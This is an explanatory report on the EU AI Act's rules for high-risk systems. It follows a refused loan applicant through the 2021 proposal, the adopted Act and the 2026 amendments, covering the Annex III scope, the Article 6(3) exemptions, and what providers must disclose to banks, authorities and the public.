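# Transparency requirements for high-risk AI systems in the EU's proposed AI Act and their effect on access to services

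## What did the Commission propose in 2021, and why does it matter to someone refused a service?

A bank refuses a woman a loan because credit-scoring software it bought from a software company gave her a low score. The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, classes such software as "high-risk", which means that companies may sell it and banks may use it only if it meets a list of requirements. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the first draft of the law on 21 April 2021. That draft required the software company to make its product "sufficiently transparent" to the bank, but it did not require anyone to explain the refusal to the woman.

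The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, changed the proposal before adopting it in 2024, and they amended the resulting law in July 2026. Most of the proposal's structure survived, including the division of roles that did not improve the loan applicant's position.

### Provider, deployer, affected person

The European Commission built the proposal around two main roles, the provider and the "user". The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The user is any person, company or public body using an AI system under its authority, except for personal and non-professional purposes. In the loan case, the software company is the provider and the bank is the user. The adopted Act renames the user the "deployer" but changes little else about the definition, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's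 *Recital 13* shows.

The new word, "deployer", is clearer than "user". In 2021 a reader could easily have thought that a duty of "transparency to users" protected bank customers, when it protected the banks using the systems. A loan applicant is an affected person, someone about whom others use a system's output, and the proposal had no defined term for such people. Article 3 defined 44 terms, including "operator", which covered the provider, the user, the importer, the distributor and the provider's authorised representative. Affected persons appeared in the recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law, but had no role in the scheme. The adopted Act lists affected persons in the EU among those to whom it applies.

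An organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when a bank builds its own scoring model and puts it into service under its own name. Under Article 28 of the proposal, a bank would also have taken on the provider's duties if it put its name on a system it had bought, changed the system's intended purpose or modified it substantially. The adopted Act keeps a version of that rule.

### Four tiers of risk

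Before drafting the Act, the Commission considered options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. It chose binding requirements for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* justifies this choice largely as a way to limit costs to cases where serious harm is likely.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the web page that announced the draft, sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk. The draft banned uses with unacceptable risk, either outright or with narrow exceptions, and allowed high-risk uses on conditions. Limited-risk uses, such as chatbots and deepfakes, had to be disclosed. All other uses were minimal risk and carried no duties. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of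 the draft, puts the vast majority of AI systems in this last group and gives spam filters and video games as examples.

The memorandum lists only three levels because it merges the bottom two, but the difference is mostly one of labels. The disclosure duties applied to particular kinds of system, whatever their level of risk, so a chatbot that also did high-risk work had to satisfy both sets of rules. Credit scoring was high-risk but not on the disclosure list, so its higher tier meant heavier duties towards the bank and the authorities without giving the applicant more information.

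Point 5 of Annex III, the proposed law's list of sensitive uses, placed credit scoring and decisions on public benefits in the high-risk tier. The Commission reasoned that a credit score can determine whether someone gets money, electricity or a telephone line, and that people who claim benefits usually depend on them and are in a weak position relative to the office that grants them.

The line between high-risk and banned systems was less clear than the pyramid of risk levels suggests. The proposal banned public authorities from scoring people's "trustworthiness" where the score led to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found it unclear whether this covered welfare agencies that score claimants with the help of commercial data. If "context" is read broadly,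 credit card records and welfare support belong to the same one because both concern money, so the ban on bad treatment in an unrelated context might not apply. The adopted Act keeps a ban on social scoring and extends it to private companies. Its list of prohibited practices has grown from four to nine, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

### A law modelled on product safety

The Commission based its high-risk rules on the New Legislative Framework, which the EU uses for toys, lifts and medical devices. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 decision on the marketing of products. Under the framework, manufacturers should check their own products before sale, on the reasoning that they know them best. For medicines, by contrast, a public authority examines and approves the product first.

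The company that sold the bank its software would have followed roughly this procedure. It states the system's intended purpose, which largely determines whether the system is high-risk. If it is, the system has to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, transparency to the user, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Before the first sale, the company checks that the system meets these requirements, a step called a conformity assessment. It signs a declaration that the system complies, keeps the declaration available to the authorities for ten years, enters the system in a public EU database, and affixes the CE mark. After the sale, it has to monitor how the system performs, and national market surveillance authorities can investigate. The adopted Act follows the same sequence.

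Under the European Commission's proposal, providers would have done the conformity assessment themselves for nearly all the uses on the Annex III list. Only certain biometric systems required assessment by an independent body, and their providers could avoid it by following official standards. If a bank provided its own credit scoring system, the assessment would have been part of its ordinary banking supervision. The same applicant might therefore have been refused credit by a bank whose model a supervisor had looked at or by one whose model only the seller had checked, depending on whether the bank built the system or bought it. The adopted Act dropped the special route for banks, so providers assess credit scoring systems themselves in either case.

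In its memorandum, the Commission justified trusting providers this far by arguing that the sector was changing fast and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. In the public consultation, more than half of those who gave a view on enforcement wanted self-assessment before sale combined with checks by authorities afterwards, and business associations were especially keen. The Commission also reserved a power to bring in outside assessors for the other Annex III uses later, which the adopted Act retains.

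Providers assessing their own systems need more specific criteria than phrases like "sufficiently transparent", and harmonised standards were meant to supply them. These are technical documents written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that standardisation was "arguably where the real rule-making in the Draft AI Act will occur", and they disliked the prospect. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, consumer groups rarely have the money or expertise to take part in their work, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over what they produce. A provider could ignore the standards and interpret the law for itself, but few would, because following them is cheaper and safer. On this account, engineers and industry delegates on standards committees would largely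 decide how much a bank learns about the software it uses to score loan applicants.

Product-safety law requires checks before sale, which protect people who never complain, and most refused loan applicants probably never do. If testing reveals that a scoring model gives disabled applicants worse scores for no good reason, and the provider fixes it, all of them benefit without having to do anything. But a conformity assessment concerns the system in general. A model can reach its declared accuracy across a hundred thousand applicants and still be wrong about one of them, perhaps because a credit bureau confused her with somebody else. A CE mark can't reveal that error, but she could spot it herself if somebody told her what the score was based on.

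### Why opacity was a problem, and three things called transparency

Recital 47 of the proposal gave the official reason for the transparency requirement, which was that some AI systems may be incomprehensible to people or too complex for them. Under the same recital, users should be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. This addresses the risk that a loan officer, for example, sees a score of 412, cannot tell what it means or when to distrust it, and follows it anyway.

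On its current page about the Act, the European Commission puts a different concern first. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for instance in an application for a public benefit. This concern is about the person affected by the decision. Helping a loan officer understand the system does not automatically help the applicant, because what the applicant can find out depends on what the bank discloses as well as on the model's complexity. Even a scorecard simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper is opaque to applicants if the bank does not show it to them.

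Much of the confusion about the proposal comes from the use of one word, transparency, for three different things.

One form of transparency is notice that AI is in use, as when a bank tells an applicant that software scored her. Article 52 of the proposal required such notice for chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes, but did not mention credit or benefits. In comments circulated by the Council of the European Union, Portugal suggested extending the transparency rules to automated decisions on credit, social benefits and insurance that considerably affect people's lives. The adopted Act did not add such decisions to the disclosure list, but it introduced a separate duty for deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

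In Article 13 of the proposal, transparency meant describing the system to those who run it. The software company tells the bank what the model predicts, how accurate it is, which groups it works badly for and how staff should supervise it. The adopted Act keeps this approach. The public database gave everyone a less detailed description. The applicant could have looked up the scoring system there, but only if she knew that the bank used one and what it was called.

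An *explanation of one decision* tells an applicant why the bank refused her a loan, for example because she missed two payments last spring or hasn't lived at her current address long enough. The 2021 proposal did not require such explanations. Article 86 of the adopted Act does, though lawyers disagree about the date from which it applies.

A notice that AI is in use, documentation of the system and an explanation of a decision can each exist without the others. A bank may announce that it uses AI but explain nothing, or have a detailed manual on its scoring model and still be unable to reconstruct any individual refusal. Of the three, only an explanation of the decision gives the applicant something to correct or contest.

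In its memorandum, the European Commission promised that transparency and traceability, together with strong checks by authorities, would make effective redress possible for affected persons. It described the disclosure duties as limited to the minimum that individuals need to exercise their right to a remedy. The proposed articles do not support these claims. Under them, information went to users, to the authorities and, in outline, to a public register. Individuals who wanted a remedy had to hope that some of it would reach them indirectly.

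Someone refused a service would most likely have relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people rights over the personal data that organisations hold about them, including protection against certain decisions made solely by automated means. The Commission intended its proposal to complement the GDPR without changing those rights.

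### From proposal to law

The law has moved slowly enough for its dates to cause trouble.

- **21 April 2021.** The Commission publishes the proposal.
- **13 June 2024.** Parliament and Council adopt the Act as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It enters into force on 1 August 2024, with its rules due to start applying in stages.
- **8 July 2026.** Parliament and Council amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which enters into force on 27 July.
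- **2 December 2027.** The requirements for Annex III systems, credit scoring among them, begin to apply. The original date was 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) records.

According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the delay arose because standards were late and member states were slow to set up their supervisory and assessment arrangements. These reasons lead back to the Act's product-safety design, which relies on providers checking themselves against standards and cannot easily start until those standards exist. Because of the delay, a bank that refuses a loan in December 2026 can still rely on scoring software whose provider has not yet had to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, more than five years after the Commission proposed them.

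## Which services did the proposal cover, and which did it leave out?

Under the proposal, software used to refuse someone a service was high-risk only if its intended purpose matched an entry in Annex III. Point 5 of that annex had a broad heading, "access to and enjoyment of essential private services and public services and benefits", but its three entries were fairly narrow and covered only public benefits, credit and emergency dispatch. Any other service fell outside point 5, even if people badly needed it. Parliament and the Council kept the heading almost unchanged, reworded all three entries and added a fourth.

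### Benefits, credit and emergency dispatch

Point 5(a) of the European Commission's proposal covered software that public authorities, or private contractors processing claims for them, use to assess people's eligibility for "public assistance benefits and services" and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A jobseeker might therefore encounter a high-risk system when she applied, when the office cut her payment because she had found part-time work, and when it later demanded money back. In recital 37, the Commission listed social protection, non-discrimination, human dignity and an effective remedy as the rights at risk. It added that the law should not hamper "innovative approaches in the public administration", but point 5(a) contained no exemption for such approaches. The adopted Act keeps this entry but limits it to "essential" benefits and services.

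Point 5(b) covered software that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies) or establishes their credit score. The reasons in recital 37 included the effect on access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications, and the risk of discrimination. Scoring may repeat old patterns of discrimination, for example against ethnic minorities or disabled people, or create new ones, which are harder to detect because nobody has a list of them to test against.

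The Commission's proposal exempted credit scoring systems that "small-scale providers" put into service for their own use. These providers were micro and small enterprises, which EU law defines as having fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets. A small lender that wrote its own scoring model was therefore exempt from the high-risk rules. If it bought the model from a large software company, that company was the provider and had to comply, as did a small firm that sold its model to others. The Commission argued that the exemption's impact would be very limited in scale and that the market offered alternatives. A lender's small size does limit how many people it can wrongly refuse, but it doesn't reduce the harm to each of them. The argument about alternatives is weakest for customers who went to a small lender because the large banks had already refused them.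 The adopted Act dropped the exemption.

Point 5(c) covered software that dispatches emergency first response services, such as firefighters and medical aid, or sets their order of dispatch. Unlike the entry on benefits, it applied to private operators, such as ambulance companies, as well as public authorities. The Commission included these systems because they make decisions in situations critical for life, health and property. Testing before sale matters more here than for credit, because an explanation is of little use to a caller whose ambulance came too late. The adopted Act also keeps this entry and widens it.

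### What the 2021 list left out

Insurance was the proposal's largest omission. An insurer could have used AI to refuse someone life cover, or to double the price of a health policy, without having to meet any of the duties for high-risk systems. The adopted Act extends those duties to life and health insurance, but not to other kinds of insurance.

The proposal only partly covered tenant screening. Recital 37 mentioned housing only as something that credit scores affect, and no entry specifically covered a private landlord's choice of tenant. Software that estimated whether an applicant would pay the rent plausibly counted as evaluating creditworthiness, but software that searched for old disputes with landlords or predicted noise complaints did not. A social housing office that screened applicants in the same ways would have come under the entry on benefits.

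Point 5 of Annex III covered credit checks by phone and electricity companies, but it would not have applied if a company refused a customer because its software flagged the customer's identity as doubtful or predicted that the customer would be expensive to serve. Annex III also listed electricity under critical infrastructure, but that entry covered only safety components whose failure could endanger many people at once, and not a company's decision about whether to connect a household.

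The proposal left out private healthcare because its entry on benefits covered only public authorities and those acting for them. Some medical software was still high-risk because it was a medical device that needed outside assessment, but that classification concerns the device's safety, not whether a clinic accepts a patient. The adopted Act names healthcare services in the entry on benefits but keeps the restriction to public authorities, so the entry still doesn't cover a private clinic's own admissions software.

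The heading of point 5 still had a practical use, because the proposal let the Commission add entries to Annex III later within the areas named in the headings. Tenant screening would have fitted easily under "essential private services". The Commission has a similar power under the adopted Act, but the list is exhaustive until it uses that power.

### Was a scorecard AI? Was a set of rules?

All of this depended on the software being AI. Many lenders use a scorecard that few people would call artificial intelligence. It is based on logistic regression, a statistical method that uses past loans to fit a weight to each fact about the borrower, so that the weighted total gives a probability of default. The lender can then round the weights into points, adding some for a steady job and subtracting some for a missed payment.

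Article 3 of the European Commission's proposal defined an AI system as software that uses at least one technique from Annex I and generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Annex I listed three families of technique: machine learning, "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", and statistical approaches together with search and optimisation. A logistic-regression scorecard counted as a statistical approach, and arguably as machine learning too.

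Rule-based eligibility programs were slightly harder to classify. Annex I named expert systems and deductive engines, so a program that encoded the conditions of a benefits law as rules and derived conclusions from them counted as AI. A few lines of ordinary code checking that a claimant is over 67 and has paid contributions for 35 years might have counted too, since the annex set no minimum level of complexity. A drawback of this broad definition was that systems anyone can follow would have carried the same documentation duties as opaque ones. There was still a reason to include simple systems, because a mistake in a simple rule affects every claimant to whom the rule applies.

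Parliament and the Council abandoned the list of techniques. Under the adopted Act, an AI system has to infer from its input how to generate its output, and the recitals exclude systems that only execute rules defined solely by people. A hand-coded eligibility program is therefore most likely outside the Act, and anyone it wrongly refuses would have to rely on other law. The scorecard is more debatable. A computer derived its weights from data, which looks like inference, but the finished product only adds up points. The Commission does not resolve this in its 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Their main credit example is a system that turns payment behaviour and income into a number, and it does not mention the technique. The Commission has issued separate guidelines on the definition of AI.

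### Fraud detection in benefits offices

Suppose a benefits office uses software to score each claim for fraud risk and send the highest-scoring ones to an investigator, much as the Dutch system SyRI did until a court stopped it in 2020. Did the 2021 entry on benefits cover this software?

Read literally, the proposal did not cover software that picks out people for benefits investigations, because the investigator, not the software, evaluated eligibility in the ordinary sense and revoked benefits. The argument for covering it was that the people it picked out would face questions, delays and perhaps suspension that others would not, and that recital 37 was aimed at software that helps determine whether an office denies or reclaims a benefit. The law enforcement entries in point 6 would not reliably have filled the gap, since they applied to law enforcement authorities and most benefits offices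 are not law enforcement authorities. Neither the proposal nor the wording of the adopted entry settles the question.

### The adopted list

Recital 58 of the adopted Act replaces the proposal's recital 37 and gives broadly the same reasons, but adds financial exclusion as a risk of AI in insurance. The entries changed more than these reasons did.

| Service | Proposal, 2021 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
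| Public benefits | Eligibility for public assistance benefits and services; granting, reducing, revoking and reclaiming them | The same, for "essential" benefits and services only; healthcare services named |
| Credit | Creditworthiness and credit scores, except small-scale providers' systems for their own use | Creditworthiness and credit scores, except systems for detecting financial fraud |
| Insurance | Not listed | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
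| Emergencies | Dispatch and its order of priority; firefighters and medical aid named | Also the evaluation and classification of calls, and patient triage; police named |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, illustrate these entries with dozens of examples. The guidelines are not binding, and in the companion text on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the Commission accepts that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation by a month, to 23 July, and promised a final version by the end of the year. There is no sign of one as of early December. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*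 (2026) reports that the Commission is also consulting, until 15 January 2027, on the template that some deployers must use to assess their systems' effect on fundamental rights.

#### Benefits

The entry on benefits covers only "essential" ones, but the European Commission reads that word as including most of the welfare state, from sickness, unemployment and housing benefits to childcare and social housing. The Commission excludes tax relief, even where it supports people financially, because it is not itself a benefit or service. If a government helped poor families through the tax code instead of cash payments, the software it used to do so would therefore not be on the list.

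The Commission also interprets "evaluating eligibility" broadly. Software that ranks applicants for social housing, divides scarce hours of home care or decides which unemployment claims are handled first is high-risk, because waiting longer also affects access. A system that recommends an outcome to a case handler is high-risk even if an official makes the final decision. Software that only assigns claims to officials is not high-risk.

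The Commission classes software as high-risk if it flags applications for sickness benefit as suspicious, even though a case handler then takes over, because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. This seems right, since a flag can affect claimants before anyone reaches a formal decision. But the draft's passage on insurance is not entirely consistent with this. It cites recital 58 for the view that fraud detection is generally not high-risk, although the recital is about fraud in financial services. A benefits office that wanted to avoid the rules could quote the Commission's broader paraphrase.

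#### Credit

For banks, however, the Act exempts tools whose main purpose is to detect forged identity papers or altered payslips. In the European Commission's view, these tools remain exempt even if their output feeds into the credit assessment. The woman's loan application might have been refused because of a low score, which comes from a high-risk system, or a fraud alert, which comes from a system with no high-risk duties. Anti-money-laundering software is also exempt as long as it does not assess creditworthiness.

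The Commission defines creditworthiness as someone's ability and willingness to pay for credit or services. This definition supports classifying software as high-risk if it predicts whether a tenant will pay the rent. So does one of the draft's examples, in which a credit agency's system is high-risk even though the agency only passes its scores to others, who decide on loans, housing, healthcare or telecommunications. The Act would cover much tenant screening this way, but not screening for anything other than payment.

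Elsewhere the draft narrows the entry. The Commission treats only some financial services as essential, among them loans, mortgages, bank accounts and overdrafts, and leaves out premium credit cards and "leisure/travel loans". To rely on this exclusion, a provider must show that its system is used only for non-essential services. The limit comes from the heading of point 5, since the entry on credit refers to the creditworthiness of natural persons without qualification. It seems to conflict with the Commission's statement, a few pages later, that fraud detection is the only ground for exemption.

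Software that only sets the interest rate is not covered, even if it uses a credit score, while a system that both scores borrowers and sets their rates is covered. But the Commission says elsewhere in the draft that it will judge linked systems as a whole where their joint output materially influences a decision, so that providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting one system into two. It is therefore also unclear whether the rules would cover a separate pricing tool that offers a borrower a ruinous rate.

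The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, but a system that scores an unincorporated business using only business data is not high-risk. A system that assesses an owner who personally backs a company's loan is not high-risk either, because the company is the main beneficiary.

#### Insurance and emergencies

The new insurance entry covers decisions about whether to offer life or health insurance, and on what terms and at what price. The European Commission extends it to private long-term care insurance, some personal pensions and policies that pay off a mortgage if the borrower dies. The entry excludes car and home insurance. It also excludes claims handling, although the Commission concedes that this may affect how people enjoy their cover. Software that sets a health insurance premium is therefore high-risk under this entry, while software that helps an insurer refuse to pay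 for an operation is not.

The adopted Act covers tools that advise emergency call handlers. Software that analyses a call, compares it with earlier calls and warns of a possible life-threatening emergency is high-risk, even though a human decides whom to send. Under the 2021 wording, a provider could have argued that such a tool was not covered because it neither dispatched anyone nor set priorities. Software that transcribes a call and picks out relevant keywords remains outside the high-risk category because, in the Commission's view, it does not evaluate or classify the call. The distinction is a fine one, since somebody has to decide which words are relevant. Hospital triage software is also listed as high-risk, unless it qualifies as a medical device and comes under the rules for products. Software that books appointments or predicts when a bed will be free is not listed.

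### The Article 6(3) filter

Under the proposal, every system that matched an entry in Annex III was high-risk. Article 6(3) of the adopted Act allows a provider to take its system out of the category again if the system is intended to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents or finding duplicates;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished report;
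- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating files.

All four conditions are meant to cover systems that do not materially influence the outcome. A system needs to meet only one, and there is no further test of whether it is dangerous. Providers assess their own systems. The European Commission wants them to read the conditions narrowly, and notes that they must document their reasoning before sale and enter the system in the EU database. Market surveillance authorities can check the classification, order the provider to comply, and fine providers that misclassified a system to get round the rules.

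The filter is not available to systems that profile people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting how they will behave is. A credit score predicts whether a particular person will repay, so the filter is almost useless for credit scoring. For the same reason, it would not be available to software that rates how likely claimants are to commit fraud.

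The filter matters mostly for clerical tools in benefits offices. The Commission uses two example chatbots to show how it would apply it. The first tells a case handler how old an applicant is, so its provider can use the filter because the chatbot only retrieves a fact. The second answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility and stays high-risk because it influences the decision.

The Commission would also exempt software that summarises medical reports for the official who decides on a healthcare benefit, provided that the official reviews the relevant information in the reports first. This is its least convincing example. People use summaries to avoid reading the whole file, and a summary that leaves out a diagnosis can lead to a refusal just as a low score can. The provider classifies the software before selling it, so it cannot know how carefully a hurried case handler will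 check the reports. If the exemption applies, neither the provider nor the benefits office has any of the Act's high-risk duties for that tool. The rule on linked systems offers some protection, because a summariser loses its exemption if it feeds a second program that recommends an outcome. The Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents that work together.

### Systems already in use

A system that matches an entry and fails the filter may still not have to comply for years. Systems on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start in December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a bank could keep using a scoring model from 2026 as long as it did not significantly change the design. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines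 on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* in the legal newsletter datalawgy. This gives people who claim benefits a final date for compliance that loan applicants do not have.

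## What did providers have to disclose, and to whom?

Under the 2021 proposal, the software company in the loan case had to give the bank a manual, keep a much fuller technical file ready for the authorities and enter its product in a public database. Neither the company nor the bank had to give any of this to the refused applicant, though she could have read some of it in the database if she had known which product to look for. The adopted Act keeps this arrangement but changes the details.

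### How much transparency was "sufficient"?

Article 13(1) of the European Commission's proposal required providers to design high-risk systems so that their operation was "sufficiently transparent" for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A separate paragraph covered the manual, so it was not clear that a software company could sell a bank an unintelligible system and make up for it with good documentation.

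The second sentence of Article 13(1) required "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" so that the provider and the user could meet their obligations. Most of the bank's obligations were in Article 29, which required it to follow the instructions for use, ensure that any input data it controlled were relevant, monitor the system based on the instructions and keep the logs. If the bank had reason to think that the system posed a risk to people's safety or rights, it had to stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor.

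This was close to circular, because the bank mainly had to understand the system well enough to follow instructions the provider had written. Article 29 also did not require the bank to give reasons to a refused customer. A provider could therefore argue that its software was transparent to the appropriate degree even if the bank could not tell the woman why it had turned her down. The adopted Act keeps both sentences almost word for word.

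### What the bank would have received

Article 13(2) required instructions for use that were "concise, complete, correct and clear", as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to users. The requirements to be concise and complete conflict, and it was unclear who had to be able to understand the instructions. The user was the bank, which employs both statisticians and branch staff, and a manual that satisfied the statisticians might have meant nothing to the branch staff.

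Article 13(3) of the proposed Act listed what providers had to disclose. Nearly all of those items remain in the text in force since July 2026, which is on the European Commission's *Article 13* page.

| Item in the 2021 proposal | Example for a credit scoring model | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | The software company's name and address | Same |
| Intended purpose | Scoring applicants for consumer loans in one country | Same |
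| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and circumstances that may affect them | How well the scores predicted default in tests; a warning that a recession may make them less reliable | Names accuracy metrics explicitly |
| Foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | Staff may treat the score as final | Same in substance |
| Performance for the people or groups on whom the system is to be used | Weaker predictions for recent immigrants with short credit histories | Only "when appropriate" |
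| Input data specifications, or other relevant information about the data sets, when appropriate | Which facts about the applicant the bank must enter, and in what form | Same |
| Changes planned before the first conformity assessment | Yearly retraining on new loans | Same |
| Human oversight measures, including technical aids for interpreting outputs | A screen that marks scores close to the cut-off | Same |
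| Expected lifetime and maintenance | Replace after five years; install updates | Adds computing resources and the frequency of maintenance |

Disclosing a model's accuracy is of little use without a sensible metric. If 5 in every 100 borrowers default, a model that predicts that nobody will default is right 95% of the time but useless to a bank. Credit analysts therefore often measure how often a model gives a borrower who later defaults a worse score than one who repays, which guessing would achieve half the time. Article 15 of the proposal required providers to declare the relevant metrics in the instructions, but it did not prescribe any, and neither does the adopted Act.

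The item on groups was ambiguous because the "persons or groups of persons" for whom the provider had to report performance could mean subgroups, such as disabled or young applicants, or loan applicants as a whole. On the second reading, a single overall figure would be enough. The adopted wording, "specific persons or groups of persons", points more clearly to subgroups, but it also lets the provider omit these figures when it considers them inappropriate. Such an omission would make it harder for a bank to find out which groups its software serves badly.

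The item on input data had a similar gap. A provider could describe the data that the bank had to enter *or* give other relevant information about the training, validation and test data. A list of input fields might have satisfied this requirement, even if the model had been trained on loans made fifteen years earlier in another country.

The list did not require the provider to describe how the model turned an application into a score. The bank would have learned how often the model was right, but not necessarily by how many points a missed payment lowered the score. It could still have asked for this information in the contract, though a large bank would probably have got it more easily than a small one.

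#### The person who oversees the system

Article 14 dealt with individual staff. The provider had to design the system so that people could oversee it effectively, either by building in oversight measures or by specifying measures for the bank to carry out. As appropriate to the circumstances, these had to enable the person in charge to do the following:

- "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions;
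- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene or stop the system.

A loan officer who sees a score of 412 and knows that the cut-off is 450 can interpret the score in a limited sense, but will find it harder to override. An officer who knows only that the model is usually right rarely has a reason to think it is wrong about a particular applicant. The officer would need to know something about the applicant's case that the model did not take into account or processed incorrectly, which is easier to identify if the officer knows what information the model used.

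The adopted Act lowers the standard from "fully understand" to properly understanding the *relevant* capacities and limitations. It also puts more of the burden on the bank. The proposal had left banks free to organise their own staff. Under the Act, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in its summary of deployers' duties, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and support them.

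#### Data protection impact assessments

Under Article 29(6) of the proposal, users also had to draw on the manual's Article 13 information when assessing data protection risks. The GDPR requires an organisation to assess these risks and decide how to reduce them before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The adopted Act keeps the duty to use this information where such an assessment applies, as myctrl.tools' *Article 26.9* shows.

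This link was sensible because a bank can't assess the risks of software it doesn't understand, and the manual's figures on weak performance for some groups are what such an assessment needs. But the GDPR does not oblige the bank to publish the assessment, so the information could have made the bank more careful about using the score without ever reaching the person scored.

### What the authorities could have demanded

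Before the first sale, providers had to write technical documentation describing the inner workings of their systems, and they had to keep it up to date. Article 11 required the documentation to demonstrate compliance, and Annex IV of the proposal set its minimum contents. These included the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the provider had optimised the system for, how much the different parameters mattered, the origin of the training data, and signed test reports. If a scoring model gave heavy weight to how long an applicant had lived at her current address, a reader should have been able to learn that from the documentation. A bank using the model, however, had no right under the proposal to see any part of the documentation except the instructions for use.

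Under the proposal, providers would have kept the technical documentation and given it to the authorities only on request. Since providers of credit scoring systems would mostly have assessed their own compliance, quite possibly nobody outside the company would ever have read it. The adopted Act keeps this requirement and lets smaller companies supply the documentation in a simplified form.

#### Logs

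Article 12 required high-risk systems to log events automatically while they ran, so that people could trace how the system had functioned and notice emerging risks. The European Commission specified minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log had to include the period of each use, the database searched, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For credit scoring, the proposal required traceability appropriate to the system's purpose and left the details to standards.

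The proposal did not clearly require logs to record every input and the version of the model, which would have let someone rerun the woman's application. A log of only error messages and average scores would have been useful for monitoring but would not have helped her.

The information needed to reconstruct a refusal could also have been split between the software provider, which knew the model, and the bank, which might never have seen the formula. If the bank ran the software on its own computers, it had the application and the logs, because the provider had to keep logs only when it controlled them. In that case, the provider might not have known about the applicant.

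#### Access to data and code

Article 64 gave market surveillance authorities full access to the provider's training, validation and test data. They could also obtain the source code if they gave reasons and needed it to judge whether the system complied. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, could demand any documentation the law required if they needed it to carry out their mandate. If the documents did not settle whether somebody had broken the law, these bodies could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

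This was probably the applicant's best way to have the model itself examined. If she suspected that the software penalised disabled people, she could have complained to an equality body, which could have examined the file and had the system tested. But she first needed grounds for suspicion, and the body needed time and expertise. Under the adopted Act, both kinds of authority keep their access, but a market surveillance authority can now obtain source code only after tests and checks of the other material have proved insufficient.

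Article 70 required authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code, with exceptions such as the disclosure of wrongdoing in the public interest. An equality body could presumably have told the applicant that it had found discrimination, but it would have had much more difficulty sending her the model's weights if the provider regarded them as a trade secret. The adopted Act keeps the confidentiality duty.

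#### Why banks had their own rules

The European Commission wanted banking supervisors to enforce the AI rules on AI systems that banks provide or use, because EU banking law already regulates banks' internal governance and so, to some extent, their software. A bank that followed those governance rules would also have met the proposal's duty to run a quality management system if it was a provider, and its duty to monitor the AI system if it was a user. It could keep its technical documentation and logs among its existing governance records.

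This saved banks from doing the same work twice and gave the file to inspectors who already knew the bank. But it had a drawback for refused applicants, because banking supervisors worry most about whether a bank will fail. A model that lends too freely can ruin a bank, while one that wrongly refuses reliable borrowers loses it some business. A supervisor short of time therefore has good reason to look harder for excessive lending than for wrongful refusals.

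The special rules applied only to credit institutions, meaning companies that take deposits and lend. A lender that took no deposits had to follow the ordinary rules. The adopted Act extends most of the relief to other financial institutions subject to EU governance rules, such as insurers.

### What the public and the applicant could have found out

Under Articles 51 and 60, the provider had to register an Annex III system in a public database run by the Commission before selling it. Annex VIII of the proposal required a brief entry that named the provider and the product, described the intended purpose, listed the countries where the product was available and included the declaration of conformity. The provider also had to upload the instructions for use, with an exemption for biometric identification, law enforcement and migration systems but not for credit scoring.

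The public would therefore have been able to read the same manual as the bank, although the wording of Article 13 suggests narrower access. A consumer organisation could have compared the manuals of ten scoring products and asked why one performed much worse for young borrowers. Publication might also have made the manuals worse, because a company that expects journalists and competitors to read its list of known weaknesses has a reason to keep that list short and vague.

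The database had no entries for banks that only used a system, so the applicant could not have used it to find out which product had scored her. The adopted Act keeps the database and the uploaded instructions, and adds a short description of the information a system uses and its operating logic. It also requires public authorities to register the high-risk systems they use, so a benefit claimant may be able to find the right entry. Private banks do not have to register their use, so their customers still have to ask which system was used.

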